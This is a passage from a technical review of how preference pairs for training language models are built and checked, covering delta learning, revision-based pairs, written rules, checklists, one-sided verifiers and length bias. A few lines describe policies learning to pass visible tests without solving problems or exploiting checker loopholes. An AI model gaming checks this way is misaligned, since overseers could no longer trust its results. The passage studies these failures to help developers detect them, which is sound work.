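| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 56.1 | 30.3 | Several models, mostly much stronger |
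| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.7 | 31.7 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 54.2 | 30.3 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 52.1 | 29.9 | 45.8 |

Training on the best small-model pair matched training on the original data. Even the 1.5B model, which scored 11 points below the policy, produced chosen answers that improved the policy. The best pair raised TruthfulQA by about 11 points but PopQA by only 2. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 15.7 on PopQA, about half the policy's score, so it could add few facts. The pairs probably made the policy better at using the knowledge it already had, or at avoiding tempting wrong answers, and added little knowledge. None of the 11 benchmarks measures calibration.

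Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from all the possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average difference in rating between the paired answers until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the policy worse, and both used very strong models, with the 72B model's answers preferred over those of the 32B or 14B model. During training on these pairs, the policy became less likely to write either answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good behavior, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

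The gains were also smaller for models that had already finished their training as assistants. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 after it was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels, the score fell to 63.2.

*Olmo 3* (2025) applies the delta learning recipe on a larger scale to train an open model. Its developers took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. This relies on delta learning's easy way of labelling answers by model size more than on its claim about weak answers, because a 32B model is hardly weak. The developers also added pairs judged by a GPT model, for which they found it critical to widen the difference between the two answers. They included conversations with several turns as well, some of which ended with an answer from GPT-4o paired with one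 from GPT-3.5. Olmo 3 therefore shows that developers find size-based pairs useful as one ingredient, but it doesn't test those pairs alone. The developers also noticed that the larger models wrote longer answers.

### What else separates two models

Length is one of many habits that can distinguish two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how far such a habit gives the label away. Suppose the stronger model uses a feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the weaker one in a share $p_r$. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

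$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\left|p_c-p_r\right|$$

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%, guessing that the answer with bullet points came from the stronger model, and choosing at random when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the two models keep the same habits on new prompts. In a dataset with many models and a judge, the same model's answers win some comparisons and lose others, so its habits are less useful for predicting which answer is preferred.

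Curci and colleagues found that training on answers from a single pair of models worked less well than training on the original judged data from many models. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 1B averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks. Training on the original data added 4.80 points. When they replaced the answers with those of a single pair of models, the average change across several such pairs was −0.14 points. They saw a similar shortfall on six other models from several families.

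Some unwanted differences were easy to find. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B for 82% of prompts, and Gemma 2 27B wrote a longer answer than Gemma 2 9B for 87%. The OLMo 2 pairs barely differed in length but also trained poor policies. Curci and colleagues therefore gave a classifier only the formatting features of answers to math problems, such as bold text and hash marks. It ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and every time for another.

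They then drew answers from nine models, which they sorted into three tiers by benchmark results, without using a judge. Three of the four trained policies improved more than with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. The results were still well below those with judged data.

It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues had so much more success. Most models in the later study were finished assistants, for which Geng and colleagues had also found only small gains, but OLMo 2 1B was not one. Curci and colleagues did not repeat the best earlier experiment with the same models or remove the differences in style to see whether performance recovered, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. The safer conclusion is that a single pair of models can match judged data in some cases, but developers shouldn't expect this without testing.

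What policies learn from pairs in mathematics is similarly uncertain. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used one model to make pairs with every combination of right and wrong final answers, including pairs in which both were wrong, and trained a larger model on each set. Correctness contributed to the improvement but was not the main factor. Much of the signal came from the quality of the reasoning. A policy can therefore improve at mathematics from pairs that do not consistently contrast a right answer with a wrong one.

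### Revising one answer to make the other

Two models usually answer the same question differently from the first sentence on, but an editor can leave most of an existing answer unchanged. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) introduced Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), which makes pairs by editing. The policy answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

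In their example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to the table. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote that only two of the five were in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo kept the outline of the answer and corrected the number to three, but it also added that Paris is famous for its food, which has nothing to do with the error. So even in this showcase pair, the corrected answer is longer as well as more accurate.

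Across the whole dataset, GPT-4 Turbo evidently rewrote a good deal when revising answers. The two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two separate answers from the same policy. Turning one answer into the other took 1,108 single-character edits on average for CLAIR pairs, compared with 1,258 for the separate answers.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used 32,000 prompts to make four datasets and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on each. They tested the resulting models on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the best gain in percentage points on two versions of the test, first with DPO and then with the training objective that worked best for each dataset.

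| Chosen and rejected answers | June, DPO | June, best objective | August, DPO | August, best objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR: GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the policy's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Two answers from the policy, ranked by a judge | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Answers from other models, ranked by a judge | +1.10 | +2.70 | +4.30 | +4.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own new answer over the policy's answer | −5.00 | +2.45 | −3.10 | +5.05 |

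CLAIR's main reported gain of 7.65 points required a different loss function, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed for cases where the chosen answers are better than the policy's own. That gain also came from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected by their scores on the test itself, and the average gain across the checkpoints was 2.93 points. On the August questions, CLAIR scored only 0.6 points higher than judged pairs of the policy's own answers. The judged pairs scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers.

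Comparing the revisions with new answers from GPT-4 Turbo gives better evidence that revision helps. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer in both datasets, and the policy wrote the rejected one. With DPO, the policy scored higher when trained on the revisions than on the new answers, by 5.6 points in June and 8.2 points in August. The new answers raised the score most when the policy imitated them through supervised fine-tuning. They apparently worked less well in pairs because they differed from the policy's answers in too many irrelevant ways.

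The label's accuracy depends on the editor's ability to improve the answer. In a related test, *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had Yi-34B-Chat revise its own answers. GPT-4 preferred the revision in only 55.5% of 200 pairs, and a smaller judge preferred it in 50.5%. When the first answer was already good, asking the model to improve it often produced a longer answer with unnecessary detail. CLAIR avoids some of this by using a stronger editor, which costs more.

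An editor can also damage a good answer on purpose and use the original as the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues suggest this as a way to make pairs without a strong model. The labels should be more reliable, since inserting a mistake is easier than finding and correcting one, but the policy may learn to avoid artificial mistakes that it would never have made. For factual claims, developers can also check the facts before choosing the label, as the section on factual accuracy explains.

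### Six sources of contrast side by side

In PopAlign, Wang and colleagues applied six methods to the same prompts, so the methods can be compared. Yi-34B-Chat wrote the chosen answers, and also the rejected ones except where the contrast required another model. The table shows how often, in 200 pairs for each method, two judges agreed that the chosen answer was better.

| Source of the contrast | GPT-4 agreed | PairRM, a smaller judge, agreed |
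|---|---|---|
| Instructions to think first about how to write a good or a bad answer | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| Larger against smaller model (34B and 6B) | 88.0% | 73.0% |
| Higher-ranked against lower-ranked model of similar size | 84.0% | 65.5% |
| Good against bad worked examples in the prompt | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| Opposed labels, as in RLCD | 75.5% | 56.5% |
| Revised against original answer | 55.5% | 50.5% |

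Pairing outputs from different models gave more reliable labels than prompting one model with the short opposed labels used in RLCD. But the best method used opposed prompts and had the model first plan what would make the answer good or bad. The two judges disagree by as much as 19 points, so the order of the methods is more informative than the exact percentages.

Wang and colleagues used PopAlign, which combines all six kinds of pairs, to train Yi-6B-Chat with DPO. The model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 11.8 to 19.0, compared with 16.9 for their version of RLCD and 15.8 for training on the prompts' original preference labels. On Arena-Hard, another test of general quality, PopAlign scored 5.5, slightly below the 5.7 for both context distillation and training on the original labels. PopAlign's lead over RLCD may not be due only to the variety of its contrasts, because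 it also makes six pairs for every prompt where RLCD makes one.

Label accuracy did not fully predict which pairs were useful. The revised answers had the least reliable labels, but they reduced harmfulness when used alone. Adding them to the other five kinds improved the results further. Wang and colleagues suggest that these pairs may have acted as regularization, keeping the policy from fitting the other pairs too closely. The tests covered helpfulness, harmlessness and general quality, but did not measure factuality or calibration separately.

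### Letting a written rule decide

With a written rule, developers don't have to control how the answers differ, because they can sample ordinary answers and apply the rule afterwards. A person or program still has to judge the answers, but the question is narrower than "which answer is better?"

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) is an early example of using written rules to specify what a good refusal looks like. For a request that the model should firmly refuse, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a short apology with a statement that the model can't help. It deducts a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, and gives 1 point to any answer with forbidden content. If a user asks how to build a bomb, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would score 7, and the same sentence followed by a remark about the user's character would score 6. These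 two answers form a preference pair that differs by one sentence.

The rules do not measure whether an answer is helpful, so OpenAI combined them with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. If the helpfulness model scores bomb-making instructions three points above a refusal, the safety score must favor the refusal by more than three points to reverse the order. OpenAI therefore used the rankings from the rules to fit a separate safety reward, which takes as input only the listed features of each answer. It then trained the final policy with reinforcement learning on the combined reward, so the pairs serve mainly to set the weights in the safety reward.

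A fixed rule works for refusals because most good refusals look alike. Most other requests need different criteria each time. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) proposes writing a new list of criteria for every prompt. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), differs from RLCD by one letter but has a different procedure:

1. Small models of several sizes answer the prompt, with varying success.
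2. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the prompt and these answers and lists ways in which an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions. It gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The policy writes two new answers.
4. The large model scores each answer on each question 25 times, and the developers take the average. If a program can check the requirement, its result of 0 or 100 is averaged with the model's score.
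5. The answer with the higher weighted total becomes the chosen one.
6. Only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one question go into DPO.

Suppose the prompt asks for a product description with the letter R at least three times, and a checklist has one question about the letter and one about relevance, weighted equally. The first answer scores 90 for the letter and 70 for relevance, while the second scores 30 and 90. The averages are 80 and 60, so the first answer wins although it is less relevant. A checklist makes the reasons for a preference visible, but the preferred answer in a pair can still be worse on some of the questions.

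The developers made 130,000 checklists for prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those prompts. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as length limits, and InFoBench tests more open-ended ones.

| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| The same large model as judge, without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
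| The same judge, scoring four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The most instructive comparison is with the judge that had no checklist, because it was the same model with nearly the same prompt. Using it made the policy worse on both tests, whereas using the checklist improved the policy. The checklists' advantage over reward models is less general than the paper's title suggests. ArmoRM came within a point of them on InFoBench, and Skywork did much better than they did on AlpacaEval.

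Checklists also leave things out. The researchers inspected 50 by hand and rated them 82% comprehensive. In early experiments, the policy sometimes learned to write an outline instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context. Factual accuracy is harder to check, because a model that writes or applies a checklist can't reliably verify facts it hasn't learned.

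### Rules that can only prove an answer wrong

Many automatic checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes may still have bugs the test didn't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability and measured it by comparing several incomplete checks with the true results on answers from Qwen3 4B.

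| Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Share of all wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, TACO (programming) | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Public tests, CodeContests (programming) | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Format and constraint checks, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model looking for errors in its own work, OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

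When the chosen program in a pair passed the public tests and the rejected one failed, the pair can't favor a wrong program over a right one, because the rejected program is certainly wrong. But the chosen program may also be wrong. If most of the passing programs are wrong, as on TACO, the policy may learn to pass the visible tests without solving the problem.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by training only on failed answers instead of pairs. Their method, NOPO, samples 16 answers to each prompt and makes the failed ones less probable. The push against a failed answer weakens as its probability falls below what it was in the starting model. The push also depends on how many of the 16 answers passed. If four passed, it has a quarter of its full strength. If none passed, the method skips the prompt, because the model would otherwise learn to move away from its failures without any sign that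 it could do better.

The figures compare NOPO with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards passing answers and penalizes failing ones relative to their group's average. They show how often Qwen3 4B solved a CodeContests problem at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
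| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize the results with many attempts, where NOPO clearly wins. GRPO would be much better for a person who gets only one answer, even though a fifth of the programs it rewarded at the start were wrong. Training only on certain failures preserves a wider range of solutions, but it does little to make the policy's first answer correct.

False acceptances can also do harm. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty automatic checks, the damage depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the policy can find the error and repeat it. Random errors mostly slow learning, while a loophole the policy can exploit may halt its progress or make its performance collapse. The review also cites checklists as a case where a less accurate judge trained better policies than specialized reward models did. Developers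 therefore can't choose a rule by its measured accuracy alone.

### Cost, reliability and unwanted differences

The figures in this table come from different models and judges, so they give only a rough idea of how the methods compare.

| Source of the contrast | Cost | Reliability of the label | Likely unwanted differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger and weaker model | Low: two answers per prompt and no judge | GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels for Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Length, formatting and other habits of the two models |
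| Revised answer | Moderate to high: a strong editor for every prompt | Depends on the editor; close to chance when Yi-34B-Chat revised its own answers | Added detail and the editor's style |
| Fixed written rule | Careful work by experts, then cheap to reuse | Good for features that are visible in the text | Stock phrases; qualities that the rule omits |
| Checklist for each prompt | High: 25 scores for every question and answer | Best where a program can check the requirement | Qualities missing from the list; outlines in place of answers |
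| Check that can only prove an error | Low for software tests, but needs several answers per prompt | Certain for failures with exact tests; 20% to 78% of accepted answers were wrong in code and logic | Shortcuts that pass the visible tests |

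## Checking that the pairs teach the intended difference

Developers can read only a small sample of 40,000 pairs, so they need other ways to find out how many labels are right and what else separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Using pairs with a large intended difference makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves fewer hard cases for the model to learn from and often makes unintended differences larger too.

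### What a wrong label costs

Suppose that a label is right with probability $q$ and that the errors are random. Each correctly labeled pair moves the policy one step towards the intended attribute, and each mislabeled pair moves it one step back. The average movement per pair, in steps, is

$$q-(1-q)=2q-1$$

If a fraction $q$ of the labels are right, the average push in the intended direction is proportional to $2q-1$, which is 0.8 when 90% of the labels are right and 0.2 when 60% are. The pairs also differ in topic, wording and much else, which pushes the policy in random directions. Averaged over the dataset, this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio requires a number of pairs proportional to $1/(2q-1)^2$. A dataset with 60% of its labels right therefore needs $(0.8/0.2)^2 = 16$ times as many pairs as one with 90% right.

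The last two columns of the table apply this to Yang and colleagues' label checks, with a separate reward model as the reference.

| Labels | Matched the reference model | Signal, $2q-1$ | Pairs needed to equal one perfectly labeled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B, RLAIF | 44% | −0.12 | More pairs make it worse |
| Harmlessness, 7B, RLCD | 54% | 0.08 | 156 |
| Harmlessness, 30B, RLAIF | 46% | −0.08 | More pairs make it worse |
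| Harmlessness, 30B, RLCD | 60% | 0.20 | 25 |
| Helpfulness, 7B, RLAIF | 56% | 0.12 | 69 |
| Helpfulness, 7B, RLCD | 68% | 0.36 | 8 |
| Helpfulness, 30B, RLAIF | 66% | 0.32 | 10 |
| Helpfulness, 30B, RLCD | 74% | 0.48 | 4 |

For helpfulness, RLAIF would need nine times as many pairs as RLCD when LLaMA-7B generates the pairs, but only about twice as many when LLaMA-30B does. That fits the human ratings, where RLCD's large lead disappeared with the bigger model.

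The absolute numbers are less reliable, because the reference model also makes mistakes, and mistakes unrelated to the errors in the labels pull the measured accuracy towards 50%. If the reference were right three times in four, a measured 68% would correspond to a true accuracy of 86%. The harmlessness figures need even more caution, because the policy trained on RLAIF's 30B pairs avoided harm reasonably well in practice, and it should not have if most of its labels were wrong.

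Yang and colleagues also mixed human-labeled pairs into both datasets, making up 20% of each. With LLaMA-7B, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose RLCD over RLAIF then fell from 85% to 69% on harmlessness and from 85% to 56% on helpfulness. Adding a modest number of good labels seems to help most when the other labels are poor.

### The theory behind RLCD

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why opposed prompts might give better labels. Each answer has a true value for some quality, such as harmlessness. These values are spread around a mean set by the prompt, with a standard deviation of 1. In RLAIF both answers have the same mean, and the judge's estimate of each value has a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1.

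Under these assumptions, the judge labels 75% of all pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of hard pairs, whose true values differ by at most 0.2. In RLCD, the two prompts produce answers with different mean values. If these means are 3 apart, 57.4% of the labels on hard pairs are correct, because the answer from the positive prompt is still somewhat more likely to be the better one even when the two are nearly equal.

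So a wide contrast can improve the labels on hard cases as well as easy ones, but a gap of 3 is a generous assumption. In the same model, that gap makes about 98% of all labels correct and reduces hard pairs from 11% of the dataset to about 1%. The measured label accuracy for helpfulness with LLaMA-7B was 68%, which, taken at face value, corresponds to a gap of only about 0.7. At that gap, hard pairs would still make up 10% of the dataset, and RLCD would label about 52% of them correctly. RLCD's advantage in that experiment probably came more from the weakness of the judge, whose labels matched the reference only 56% of the time, than from good labels on hard cases.

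Yang and colleagues suggest that developers with a strong judge could do the opposite, by making the two answers more alike than they would be by chance and using the judge to label these harder examples.

### Errors that more data does not remove

The calculation above assumes random errors, which tend to cancel out, but systematic errors don't. If a judge picks the longer answer whenever it can't decide, the model learns that longer is better, and a larger dataset only makes it learn this more precisely.

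*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chosen answer was the longer one in 63.1% of RLCD's helpfulness pairs. In a sample of 100 pairs, chance could hide this tendency, since the standard error is about 5 percentage points. With 40,000 pairs, the standard error is about a quarter of a point, and a reward model can learn to prefer longer answers whether or not the extra words are helpful.

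### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues examined three datasets: WebGPT, which contains human judgments of long answers to questions; Stack, which contains technical questions and answers from Stack Exchange, with labels based on upvotes; and the helpfulness part of RLCD. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and ran PPO on a LLaMA-7B model that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

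To separate the effect of length from other improvements, one study sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. On RLCD, the average reward rose by 0.94, but answers of similar length improved by only about 0.25. The rest of the gain came from the model writing longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

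$$R = 1-\left|\frac{\text{length}}{L}-1\right|$$

$L$ is the target length, set to 120 tokens for RLCD. A 120-token answer scores 1 and a 60-token answer scores 0.5, regardless of content. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
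| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On all three datasets, the length formula did about as well as the learned reward. A policy trained on RLCD pairs can therefore beat its starting model by 63% to 37% without having learned much about helpfulness beyond how long helpful responses usually are.

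The annotators did not prefer answers just for being longer, however. On RLCD, the longest of eight ordinary answers averaged 117 tokens and won only 52% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate dropped to 51%. They suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so that rewarding length indirectly teaches the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive content.

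One remedy is to balance the data by removing pairs until the chosen answer is longer as often as it is shorter. This removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and the resulting policy lost to ordinary PPO by 44% to 56%. The best result was on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

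Singhal and colleagues traced the reward models' preference for longer answers to a small number of easy pairs. The models were unsure about most pairs, and when they were confident, they tended to favor the longer answer, even when it was the wrong choice. Balancing length across the whole dataset doesn't prevent this if the preferred answer is still usually the longer one in the easiest pairs.

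The bias also depends on the attribute. When the same researchers trained a reward model on human judgments of harmlessness, longer answers tended to score lower, perhaps because short refusals are usually harmless, and PPO did not lengthen the policy's answers. But the answers eventually started to look strange, so a harmlessness reward evidently has other weaknesses.

### When longer answers are better

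Singhal and colleagues accept that length can reflect informativeness, as Yang and colleagues had argued for RLCD. A person who asks how to repair a bicycle may well want an answer of 120 tokens instead of 60. Forcing both answers in every pair to have equal length could therefore remove part of the quality the pairs were meant to teach.

Many later studies account for length during evaluation by using a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. This adjustment can change which method scores higher. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared its DPO model with published results for SimPO, a variant of DPO. The DPO model had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (50.2% to 47.5%), but SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate (53.7% to 49.1%).

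Gains can still be large after adjusting for length. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, raised an 8B model's length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 36.5% with judged pairs. Preference training can therefore do much more than lengthen answers, though Singhal and colleagues' results are still a good reason to distrust raw win rates. Length control also doesn't correct for other habits, such as using bullet points or a confident tone.

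### How far apart the answers should be

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering pairs by both quality and length for a recent family of models. A large model scores four sampled answers to each prompt, and the best becomes the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one. For helpfulness, the filter keeps a pair only if the best answer scores above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. It also drops pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a looser filter, which removes a pair only if a reward model scores the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one.

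A larger gap may not always be better. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five answers from several models for each of about 41,600 prompts. They then trained the same starting model on different combinations of those answers.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7% |
| Best of five | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best of five | Second best | 33.6% |
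| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the worst rejected answer with the second-best one led to a drop of only 3 points, whereas lowering the quality of the chosen answer led to a drop of up to 11. In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected answers, widening the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 1.3 to 4.5 reward points. This raised the win rate by 0.8 percentage points. When they kept the gap roughly constant and used better chosen answers, the win rate rose by 7 to 9 points.

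This is compatible with the delta learning results, where even weak chosen answers improved a policy, because Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs also doubled the starting model's win rate. Both studies show that a mediocre chosen answer can be useful if the rejected one is worse, and Pan and colleagues also show that a better chosen answer is more useful.

Xiao and colleagues found that the gap mattered more. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from the policy itself and scored them with a reward model. From each set they picked seven answers: the best, the worst, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four starting models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

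Training usually worked best when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was two below. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this pairing gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. When the rejected answer was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate fell to 34.6%, even though the chosen answer was just as good. Pairing the best answer with the worst produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

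Differences in experimental setup account for much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' "small" gap averaged 1.3 reward points, which under the Bradley–Terry model means the better answer should win 79% of the time. They never tested nearly equal answers, where labels become unreliable. Many of their chosen answers also came from other models, so the policy could learn from them regardless of the rejected answer. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the policy had written both answers, so more of the training signal had to come from the contrast between them.

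The "worst answer" also means something different in each study. The worst of 200 answers is likely to be an outlier, about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean if the scores follow a normal distribution. The worst of five is on average only 1.2 below. When developers can't sample enough answers to estimate the distribution, Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random answers and choosing the best of as many as the developers can generate. This is close to Pan and colleagues' most successful combination.

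No single threshold is likely to suit every dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) tests a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs once the policy separates them by more than a set margin. A mild margin worked better on datasets with small reward gaps, while datasets with large gaps needed a stronger one. On one small-gap dataset, too strong a margin made the model repeat itself. LLM-jp-4's minimum of 2 points is therefore specific to its judge and set of models.

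*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects prompts rather than pairs, favoring those on which preferences between sampled answers vary widely. During training, these prompts produced a wider margin between chosen and rejected answers than a random half of the data did. But a wide margin shows only that the policy has learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, possibly by their length or style.

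### When the answers differ in too many ways

Pan and colleagues derived a formula that explains why accidental differences matter. If developers draw the chosen and rejected answers independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ and $\pi_{\text{rejected}}$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ have the same meaning as in RLHF. Suppose an answer with bullet points is 1.5 times as probable among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, its probability grows by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, relative to an answer that is equally probable in both groups. The formula applies equally to differences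 in formatting and differences in helpfulness, although real training usually stops well before this optimum.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found the clearest evidence of harm in safety training. They used several methods to make pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts and trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers. The table gives the share of each model's answers that got the worst rating, for three of the models.

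| Source of the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Existing pairs labeled by people | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Larger model's answer preferred to the policy's | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's answer preferred to the policy's | 56% | 52% | 66% |

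With only 100 requests per model, small differences mean little, but the gap between 16% and 56% is too large to be chance. The two worst methods are the ones that always label the stronger model's answer as preferred.

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. A simple classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the policy's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. When both answers in a pair came from the policy, they overlapped much more, and the loss fell slowly. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs whose answers the classifier could separate moderately well. When it could hardly separate them, the safety signal was probably too weak or inconsistent.

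The experiments did not show which shortcut was responsible. In one set of pairs, the preferred answers were ones people had chosen in an existing dataset, and the rejected answers were the policy's own. After training on these pairs, Llama 2 7B gave the worst kind of answer to 51% of requests. The figure was 49% when the two sides were matched for average length, 60% when stray formatting was removed, and 53% when the sides were matched for relevance. With 100 requests, none of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance.

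Another possible explanation is that some pairs contain two refusals. When both models refuse a harmful request, labeling by construction still marks the policy's refusal as the worse answer, and training makes that refusal less probable. The researchers did not test this, but a developer could do so by removing those pairs.

The results were different on general tasks, for which the researchers made new pairs from general prompts. Average benchmark scores hardly varied with the source of the pairs. On TruthfulQA, all six models scored higher, by 4 to 11 percentage points, when trained on pairs that preferred GPT-4o's answers than when trained on pairs of their own answers. The safety finding therefore shows that a stronger model's answer is not automatically a good example of the attribute developers want to train, and that a benchmark for one attribute can miss damage to another. It doesn't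 show that developers should always avoid answers from other models.

### A check to run before and after training

A developer can test for most of these problems with a few inexpensive steps and one extra training run.

1. **Predict the labels without reading the content.** Always guess that the longer answer is the chosen one, and count how often this is right. Then train a simple classifier on style alone, such as bullet points, bold text and opening words, and test it on prompts it has not seen. A result near 50% is reassuring. RLCD's 63% for length is a warning that a reward model could get part of the way without learning about helpfulness. If developers balance the data in response, they should also check whether the new reward model still favors length among several answers to the same prompt, as it did on RLCD.

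2. **Read a sample blind.** Shuffle the two answers in each of 200 pairs, hide the labels, and decide which answer is better on the intended attribute alone. If the reader agrees with 74% of the labels, the accuracy for the whole dataset is probably between 68% and 80%. That range is wide in practice, because labels at the lower end need almost three times as many pairs as labels at the upper end. The reader should also note any other difference that keeps recurring.

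3. **Train a control on random labels.** Keep the same pairs and training settings, but swap the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The labels now carry no information, so any improvement must come from something else in the procedure. A second control can label the longer answer as chosen every time. If it does as well as the real labels, the pairs have taught little that a preference for length would not.

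4. **Compute the error of the win rate.** For a win rate $p$ over $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If one policy wins 55% of 200 comparisons against another, the standard error of its win rate is 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 48% to 62%. This range includes 50%, so the two policies could easily be equally good. With 1,000 comparisons, the interval for the same win rate would be about 52% to 58%. A developer who expects a true win rate of 55% needs nearly 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

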